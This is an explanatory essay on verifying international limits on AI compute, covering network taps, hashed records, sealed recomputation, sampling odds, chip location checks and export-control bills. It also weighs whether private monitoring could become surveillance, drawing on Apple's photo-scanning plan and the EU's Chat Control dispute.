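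However, a total doesn't show whether the chips spent a year answering customers or training a forbidden model. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya argues that inspectors need evidence about each piece of work.

### From the cable to the verdict

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to create a trustworthy record of a data centre's work. The quicker one uses the trusted execution environments (TEEs) already built into some leading AI chips, but a state that owns the building can attack them. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers TEEs probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets. The other records the traffic on the data centre's network, and Cankaya has worked out a detailed version.

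Suppose someone asks a chatbot in the inspected country to translate a contract. The data centre's operator has already given the inspector the fingerprints of its approved models. The request travels down a cable into a group of a few hundred chips, and the translation comes back along the same cable.

A network tap on that cable copies the passing light with a splitter made of fused glass fibres. The tap hashes the data in batches, without separating individual users' requests, and sends out only the hashes. The operator keeps the full traffic and a manifest that lists what each stretch of hashes covers.

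Each side has reason to suspect the other's equipment. The inspector's country may have built the tap, so the operator gets a copy of everything the tap sends and recomputes the hashes to check that nothing else leaves. The operator's equipment then retransmits the hashes as a fresh signal, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light. The inspector's equipment gets a copy of the new signal and can confirm that the operator hasn't altered it. Both sides need to trust only simple parts such as fibre splitters, which they can examine under a microscope.

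Weeks later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, including the one that covers the translation. The operator must put the matching traffic into a sealed facility, along with the model and its settings. The facility contains at least three sets of computers: one the operator trusts, one the inspector trusts, and one from a third party. Each set confirms that the traffic matches the hash, reruns the model, and compares the result with the recorded translation. Software then checks whether the operator had declared the model and whether the rules allow this use.

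Nothing leaves the facility unless all the computers agree. If they find no problem, the inspector receives only the hashes it asked about, which counts as a pass. If a record breaks the rules, the result can identify its hash.

| Step | What the operator sees | What the inspector sees | State of the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the work | Everything | Fingerprints of approved models; perhaps labels such as "answer to a request" | Ordinary software |
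| Record the traffic | The full traffic | Nothing | Taps are on sale, but not ones hardened against a hostile state |
| Publish commitments | Every hash that leaves | The hashes and the time they arrive | Hashing is well understood; the filter for hidden signals exists as a research device |
| Choose records | The inspector's choices | The same | One-way links are on sale |
| Recompute | Its own data | Nothing | Exact recomputation works on a small model; the sealed facility is still a design |
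| Give the verdict | The verdict | Pass, or the hashes of suspicious records | Part of the same design |

An operator that can't produce traffic matching a hash has failed the check. Other failures are ambiguous. If the recomputed translation differs from the recorded one, the operator may have lied about the model, or a computer may have malfunctioned. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if governments treated every technical fault as cheating, and that cheats would pass off their cheating as faults if governments excused every fault. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate ambiguous failures.

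They would also need a limit on the number of faults. The inspector's computer could be programmed to fail when it found something interesting in the operator's data, and each failure would leak one bit of information.

Harack and colleagues would build the sealed facility in neutral territory, under the joint control of both sides. Cankaya prefers to put it inside the inspected data centre, perhaps in only three racks, so that private data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. But every data centre would then need strict guarding, because it would contain a rival's computers that process the centre's secrets.

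Neither proposal lets an inspector read the contract, but Cankaya's design requires the operator to keep it, or at least be able to reproduce the traffic. Inspectors could then recheck old records with better software, which makes it harder for a cheat to know what will escape notice. Keeping records conflicts with zero data retention (ZDR) and would create an archive that a court could demand or a hacker could steal. A treaty could reduce the risk by requiring inspectors to choose their samples within a week and letting operators delete the rest, but inspectors could not recheck the deleted records later.

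### How long would it take?

Some of the equipment is already in use for other purposes. The Frankfurt stock exchange's operator uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and telephone companies use taps to carry out wiretap orders. A wiretap gives the authorities readable conversations, but a tap for an AI treaty must send only hashes, so it has to be simple enough for both sides to confirm that it can't send anything else.

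Recomputation has to reproduce the original run exactly, including the chips' rounding. Cankaya therefore proposes that the operator record the type of chip, the exact model, the software, the way the work was divided among chips, and the number of requests processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has reproduced the rounding exactly in software for a model with 4 billion weights, but the program is not yet efficient.

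Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet check whether data centres were following rules about what they run, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They thought engineers might build and install the network devices in as little as several months. New security features inside AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and replace a large share of the chips in use. In April 2026 Harack still expected a complete system to need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

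These forecasts come from people who want governments to build such systems, and the forecasts depend on money and political will that governments have not yet committed. Cankaya leaves secure installation of the equipment to later work and invites experts to find mistakes in the design. Security is a problem even before a rival's equipment is added, because according to Harack and colleagues, no civilian AI data centre is thought to be able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state.

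### What 300 checks can find

The inspector can't recompute everything, but can catch widespread cheating by checking a small random sample. As with sampled training steps, if 1% of the records are false, an inspector who checks 300 at random will find at least one false record about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the operator kept falsifying records at that rate for a week, and the inspector checked 300 new ones every day, the operator would have less than a one in a billion chance of going undetected.

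The total number of records barely affects the chance of finding a false one. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles about 17 billion requests a day. 300 checks would cover only one request in 57 million, but the chance of finding a false record would still be 95%.

However, an operator that falsifies 1% of 17 billion records has falsified 170 million. To have the same chance of catching an operator that falsifies 0.1%, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks. If only one record is false, such as the record of an intelligence officer using an approved model to plan a cyberattack, no practical sample will reliably find it.

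The calculation also assumes that the sealed computers recognise every violation they examine. That is reasonable when they have to identify which model ran, but much less so when their software has to judge whether a conversation was part of a fraud. If the software recognised only half of the forbidden uses, 300 checks would catch at least one about 78% of the time.

### Work that leaves no record

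Undeclared chips are a separate problem. In the earlier example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, an operator that hides 1% of them has 10¹⁷ operations a second to use in secret. The hidden chips reach the strict treaty threshold of 10²⁴ operations in

10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

Real training runs don't use chips at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the same job would take about 289 days, still less than a year.

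The 300 checks can't find this work, and three million couldn't either, because the undeclared chips add nothing to the records that the inspector samples. The inspector needs full accounting, meaning evidence that no computation took place outside the declared records.

### Accounting for every chip

Electricity use is the simplest evidence. An inspector can compare a data centre's power bill with its declared work, and an unexplained load on the grid may reveal an undeclared data centre. But 100 chips out of 10,000 use only about 1% of the power, and each chip's power draw varies with its task, so an operator could probably hide a difference that small.

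More detailed readings would help the inspector but could expose the work. According to Harack and colleagues, measurements of a chip's power use taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from an AI model even when the chip's confidential-computing protections are on. Totals for a whole building don't pose this risk. The operator could also send detailed readings to the sealed facility, where software would compare them with the declared work and release only the verdict.

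The volume of network traffic is a second source. Hidden work has to get data in and results out, so Cankaya wants the recorded inputs to explain all or almost all of the traffic leaving the chips. An operator might try to bypass the taps by sending data over radio or power lines. Cankaya thinks it is much easier to keep such channels below kilobits per second than to close them completely.

Limiting outgoing data to 1,000 bits a second may be enough to stop the theft of a large model. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.12 × 10¹² bits, which would take about 35 years to send out at that rate. But a short answer to a secret question would get out in a few seconds, so the limit protects less against covert use of a model than against covert training.

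Memory tests could show that a machine has no room for undeclared work. The inspector fills all the free memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it, with a deadline for each. A machine that has deleted the data to make space for a model would have to fetch the pieces from a neighbouring machine. This takes one or two millionths of a second, about ten times as long as reading its own memory, so a tight enough deadline would expose it.

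Filling the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling its storage drives would take hours, so an operator would lose some working time with each test. The test shows how much memory the declared work uses, but not what that memory contains. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can tell one server's memory from another's by timing alone.

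Finally, inspectors can count the chips and keep them under seal. Chips often break, so one that stops responding isn't good evidence of cheating. But an operator that replaced a chip without an inspector present could connect something else. Cankaya's design keeps the public's conversations private, but it requires continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data centre and every device they touch.

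A sensor can reveal secret information even if it measures nothing about the computation. Harack and colleagues suggest that armed forces could keep inspected chips in sealed shipping containers and hide their locations. A rival could then set off a small earthquake, or another loud event, and work out a container's location from exactly when its sensors registered the event.

### Hidden sites and small models

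This equipment works only where the inspector has been allowed to install it. For sites that a government hasn't declared, other countries have to rely on satellite pictures, power-grid data, records of chip sales, and spies.

How well this works depends on the size of the forbidden project. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 3,200 chips a year at full speed. Those chips would need several megawatts of electricity and a building large enough to house them. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take only 32 chips a year, or 80 at a more realistic 40% of full speed. Thirty-two chips fit in four ordinary AI servers, which use about as much power as 30 American homes, and satellites could not pick them out.

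A strict limit is therefore much harder to verify than a loose one. A loose limit may not stay useful for long, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation. Harack and colleagues also make the cautious assumption that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

Ordinary graphics cards also make verification harder, because the most powerful ones nearly match specialised AI chips. Leaving them out of an agreement would make it far easier to run but would exempt a significant share of AI work. A rule about using small models would be even harder to verify, because a single machine can run them. Harack and colleagues expect governments to have only a limited ability to verify rules for AI in weapons, even after five years of work.

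### Can a chip report where it is?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the restrictions. A location check could help find the missing chips. A server at a known place sends a chip an encrypted challenge and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip is at most

ct / 2

kilometres away, where c is 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres of the server. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server there. It can delay its reply and appear farther away, but it can't appear closer, unless someone has copied its secret key to a device in Singapore.

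In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compares several methods and favours this timing method, backed by physical inspections. CSET concludes that the cost would be "feasible but non-trivial" and that the checks would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. That party would learn where each company keeps its chips, but nothing about the work the chips do.

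The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. As drafted, it would accept inspections, statements from companies or timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that NVIDIA's staff told him privately that the company could track its chips. The staff never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to a request for comment.

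NVIDIA publicly objects to "back doors", hidden ways into a chip, and "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips do not and should not have either, because hackers and hostile governments would learn to exploit such features. The company also has customers to reassure, since China's internet regulator had summoned it a week earlier over alleged back doors in a chip designed for the Chinese market.

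The objection is strong against a kill switch, since anyone who stole the means of activating it could shut down hospitals and banks as well as smugglers. It is weaker against a location check, which only reports where a chip is. NVIDIA itself now offers a location check through a monitoring service, presented in December 2025, that tells customers where their chips are. The service has no kill switch, as Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*.

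On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA went further and said that smaller cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use the service, now called Fleet Intelligence. The service covers more than 100,000 chips and judges their location partly from signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). This makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible for cooperative customers, but they may not work against smugglers, who have no reason to install the software. Covering smugglers would require a feature that the owner can't remove, which is closer to what NVIDIA says it opposes.

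The bill may soon become law. By 9 December 2026 it was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

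Some researchers want chips to do more than report their location. For example, a chip could require a licence that expires after a few weeks, so a government that broke an agreement would lose the use of its chips. Rival states would struggle to trust such a feature. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Both proposals therefore put most of their new equipment outside the AI chips, in simpler devices that each side can build or examine for itself.

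### Who is renting the chips?

A location check would not detect a customer in China using a chip over the internet while the chip stays in an approved data centre in Malaysia. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA plans to implement new US Commerce Department rules on remote access to servers with AI chips. The countries affected include Malaysia and Singapore.

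A cloud company has to know who its customers are, much as a bank does, to apply rules about remote access. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. A company would first have to ask all its customers whether they were foreign. It would then collect the foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and report any who trained large models with potentially dangerous abilities.

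These records contain no prompts or answers, but they identify people, which power readings do not. Combined with the dates and size of each rental, they could reveal that a start-up was preparing a new product, or that an exiled journalist had rented chips the week after a leak of government documents. They could also be misleading, because a shell company can supply genuine papers and still hide who controls it.

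A minimum size would exempt most people. One chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁴, so a student renting one for a thesis would not reach a limit at that level. But somebody who wanted 100 chips could rent ten from each of ten companies and stay below the minimum at every one. Training across ten clouds would be slower, though perhaps not by much if developers learn to train models across distant data centres. The companies would have to compare customer lists to notice this, which would create a shared register of people who rent computing power.

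## Could a private check be turned into surveillance later?

A government could later use a register of people who rent AI chips to look for exiled journalists. The risk of such function creep is bigger for checks on content. A classifier in a trusted execution environment (TEE) might report only conversations about nerve agents, but it has to process all the others too, so anyone who can change the rule for what it reports can learn much more.

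In June 2026 a reader on the LessWrong forum objected to an article about using TEEs to monitor AI. The reader thought that private monitoring could easily be turned into the ordinary kind, and that agencies that wanted to spy on everyone would do so. Another reply pointed out that people already tell chatbots about their lives, protected by little more than managers' fear of whistleblowers, so a service that could prove it was confidential would be an improvement. In a further comment, someone looked forward to AI chips that run only approved software, as iPhones run only approved apps. The discussion had moved from private AI to central control of computers within a few replies, which rather supports the first reader's objection.

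### Apple's plan to scan photos

The closest precedent is Apple's plan, announced in August 2021, to check the photos that people upload to iCloud, its storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse. Other companies scanned photos on their own servers. Apple wanted the phone to do part of the work, an approach called client-side scanning, so that the company would learn nothing about anyone's other photos.

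*Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) describes the design. Child-protection organisations would supply perceptual hashes of known images. A perceptual hash stays the same when somebody crops or resizes the picture. Apple would use a hash only if at least two organisations under different governments had submitted it. The encrypted list of hashes would be part of the phone's operating system and identical for every user worldwide. Apple would publish a fingerprint of the list so that users and auditors could check it.

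Before uploading a photo to iCloud, the phone would compare it with the list and attach an encrypted result that the phone couldn't read. Apple's servers could decrypt the results for matching photos only after an account reached a threshold, initially about 30 matches. Staff would then look at low-resolution copies of those photos and report the account if the photos showed abuse.

The threshold protected people from accidental matches. In a test on 100 million innocent photos, three wrongly matched the list. To be safe, Apple assumed a rate of one in a million. At that rate a library of N photos produces λ = N / 10⁶ false matches on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is

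Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, summed over all k ≥ 30.

For five million photos, λ is 5 and the chance is about 3 in 100 trillion. But these odds offer no protection if someone deliberately adds protest posters to the list, because saved copies of those posters would match every time. Only the two-government rule and Apple's reviewers would guard against this.

In its *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), Apple promised to refuse "any government's request to expand" its scanning for child abuse images. *Apple letting the content-scanning genie out of the bottle* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) pointed out that cryptography secured other parts of the system, but only Apple's policy about the list of images to match limited the scanning to abuse images. The UK government, for example, might override that policy with a Technical Capability Notice, which orders a company to change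 its systems.

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a paper by fourteen security researchers, including two inventors of modern cryptography, extended the argument to all client-side scanning. They argued that only policy decisions stop such a system from searching for other material that interests governments, and that a software update would be enough to extend it to text and speech. They expected the expansion to come in steps. Courts might first order companies to block intimate images shared without consent, and then copyright owners might sue to block pirated files. They acknowledged that Apple had used some of the best people in the field, but thought it had still failed to produce a trustworthy design.

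AI monitoring is easier to misuse than Apple's system in one respect, because new instructions are enough to make a language model look for something else. Apple's software could recognise only close copies of pictures on its list. But Apple's plan was more intrusive in that it put a scanner on a device people considered private, while an AI provider's machines already have to process every prompt to answer it.

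Apple paused the plan in September 2021. ECPAT's *Children's Groups Express Strong Support for Apple's New Policy* (2021) suggested that the dispute might be more about trust than about technology or privacy. The head of the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign, later wrote to Apple that the company had dropped the plan in December 2022.

In its reply, Apple (2023) wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". It asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity. Two years earlier, Apple had answered that question by pointing to its published fingerprint, identical software and outside audits, and it didn't explain in the letter why these were no longer enough. Apple never switched the system on, so nobody knows whether governments would have tried to expand it.

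### Europe's dispute over private messages

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law, called "Chat Control" by critics, against online child abuse. The proposal included scanning end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. A company can't scan such messages on its servers, so it would have to scan them on people's phones.

By November 2026, EU negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages from voluntary scanning, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest from the anoni.net community. They still disagreed about unencrypted messages. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known abuse images, new abuse images, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. The European Parliament wanted to limit searches to specific users and known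 images. It also insisted on a judge's permission, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.

A document leaked on 1 December then showed that Ireland, which was chairing the governments' side, had proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning, Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning.

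The EU's talks on message scanning ended without agreement on 8 December, Lekander (2026) reported the next day in *EU's Chat Control 2.0 talks over mass message scanning collapse*. It was the seventh round to fail, according to BRF's *Kampf gegen sexuellen Kindesmissbrauch*. A temporary law currently lets companies scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. The protection of encrypted messages went from provisionally settled to negotiable within about six months, although the technology had not changed.

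### The case for provable limits

Defenders of private checks reply that some monitoring will happen anyway, so limits that outsiders can verify are better than promises. AI companies already store conversations, and their staff read some of them. If a company searched the same conversations inside a TEE, under a published rule, it would at least have to give evidence of what it was looking for. Apple made a similar argument in 2021, when it compared its plan with how other companies scanned every photo in their clouds.

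But monitoring isn't always inevitable. After Apple dropped its private system, it chose not to scan people's iCloud photos at all, though the Heat Initiative thinks this left millions of abuse images undetected.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that much more monitoring may be necessary. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has not drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One imagined example is a way to make a nuclear bomb at home from simple materials.

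Such a bomb would be dangerous even if very few people used it. If one person in a million would set one off, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and the police would have to stop more than 99.98% of them to keep the expected number of successful attacks below one. Ordinary policing couldn't do that because it mostly acts after a crime. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers look at whatever seems suspicious. The system would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces and names until investigators needed them.

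Bostrom doesn't recommend building an extensive monitoring system now, and warns that it would risk "turnkey totalitarianism" even if nobody intends to use it that way. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its operation and showing officials only the information they need. So even the argument for extensive monitoring relies on the kind of safeguards that critics of private checks doubt.

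A monitoring system on that scale could itself cause a catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government might last indefinitely, partly because its subjects would have no freer countries to compare it with. Bostrom also explains only what would be necessary if somebody drew a black ball, and gives no way to estimate how likely that is. Monitoring that everyone would accept on the day such a bomb became possible is much harder to justify beforehand.

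Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to reduce the need for surveillance by making attacks less damaging. *My techno-optimism* (2023) calls for technologies that favour defence, such as better vaccines and more secure software. *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability* (2025) argues that the systems people depend on should be open to inspection from the software down to the chip, so that users don't have to trust the company that made them.

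Buterin also proposed an emergency brake for AI in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). Large AI chips would work only if three international bodies signed a new approval every week. The same signatures would apply to every chip, so nobody could use the brake to shut down just one country or company. An abuser would have to stop everyone's AI, including their own, which is a stronger deterrent than a promise. The brake also wouldn't reveal what the chips were doing. But it would still give three organisations power over most of the world's AI, and inspectors can't yet confirm that a finished chip has no hidden way around it.

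### Six safeguards under three kinds of pressure

Suppose a hospital's chatbot has a monitor that reports only requests about biological weapons, and somebody wants it to report patients' illegal drug use as well. A court might order this for one investigation, a new law might require it everywhere, or the AI company might choose to do it.

| Safeguard | Court order | New law | Company's change of mind |
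|---|---|---|---|
| Joint signatures | Hold if the court has power over only one signer | Fail if the law binds both | Hold if the customer can afford to refuse |
| Public log of software versions | Reveals a change, unless the court also controls the log | Reveals when the law takes effect | Reveals a change, so customers can leave |
| Keys split among parties | Protect old records if enough holders are out of reach | Fail if one law reaches enough holders | Hold if the holders are independent of the company |
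| Open rule list | Reveals the new rule, unless the order is secret | Reveals the new rule | Reveals the new rule |
| Expiry date | No help before the date | Forces a new vote, which may renew the rule | Little help if the company carries on |
| Independent courts | A higher court can overturn the order | Can strike it down if it violates a higher law | Can stop it if a law or contract forbids it |

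Joint signatures would stop the company from changing the monitoring plan alone. But the hospital signs for its patients, who have no vote and may not know that the plan exists. The company could also refuse to serve a hospital that rejected the new plan, and a law could compel both to sign. According to Reuter's report, Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, made a related point about Europe's message scanning. He argued that letting companies choose whether to carry out mass surveillance doesn't make it compatible with the rule of law. A patients' group could act as a third signer, but the same law could compel that group too.

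Splitting a key helps most when the holders make independent decisions. One method hides the key as the point where a curve, y = a + bx + cx², crosses the vertical axis. Each of five holders gets one other point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve, while two reveal nothing about the key. If each holder had a 10% chance of giving in to pressure, the chance that at least three would do so is

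10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵,

or about 0.9%. With a single holder it would be 10%. But if all five are in one country, a law that compels one will probably compel them all, and the advantage disappears. Holders in several countries are safer for the same reason that Apple wanted hashes from organisations under different governments. Splitting the key to stored records also does nothing to stop new software from reporting more in future.

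A public log is most useful against secret changes. Companies that receive a Technical Capability Notice are generally forbidden to reveal it. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new users in the UK, after *The Washington Post* reported, based on a leak, that the government had ordered it to provide access. If Apple had instead changed its software in secret, a log could have shown that something had changed, but someone would still have had to read the code to find out what.

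Open rule lists are easier to understand, since anyone can see a new line about drug use. However, a detailed list helps attackers avoid detection. A company could publish the categories and keep the exact instructions secret, but then it could broaden a category without changing its name.

The EU has already tested expiry dates with a temporary exception to its rules on confidential communications, passed in 2021 so that companies could scan messages for child abuse. Agence Europe reported in February 2024 that negotiators had agreed to extend the exception to 3 April 2026. On 26 March 2026 Parliament rejected another extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026).

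The day after the exception lapsed, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning, and the Commission would not say whether this was legal, according to Manaud in *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*.

In July the EU revived the exception until 3 April 2028. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) notes that the new version excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which was Parliament's amendment. France objected to how broad the exclusion was but accepted it to avoid a delay, according to a statement in the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). The expiry date gave Parliament a chance to narrow the rule, but it did not stop the companies. By 2028 the temporary exception will have existed for about seven years.

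Independent courts can both limit surveillance and order it. The EU's court ruled against compulsory storage of call records, but only eight years after the EU adopted the rule. Another court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted conversations. A court can block a change only if somebody knows about it, has the right to sue, and can find a law that forbids it.

### What only law can forbid

Technology can make repurposing visible or difficult, but it can't make it illegal. If a legislature orders the hospital's monitor to report drug use, the log will record the new software and the list will show the new rule, but the police will still get the reports. Preventing that requires a law that limits the monitor to biological weapons, keeps other findings out of court, and punishes anyone who expands the search. A later legislature can repeal such a law unless a constitution or treaty prevents it.

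Legal limits on monitoring also need technical support. A ban on searching for drug use is almost impossible to enforce if nobody outside the company can tell what the monitor is looking for. With a public log of what it looks for, a patient's lawyer would have evidence to show a judge.

A private check is hardest to turn into surveillance when it never reads content. A government that had only a data centre's power readings would have to install different equipment to learn what a patient had asked an AI system.
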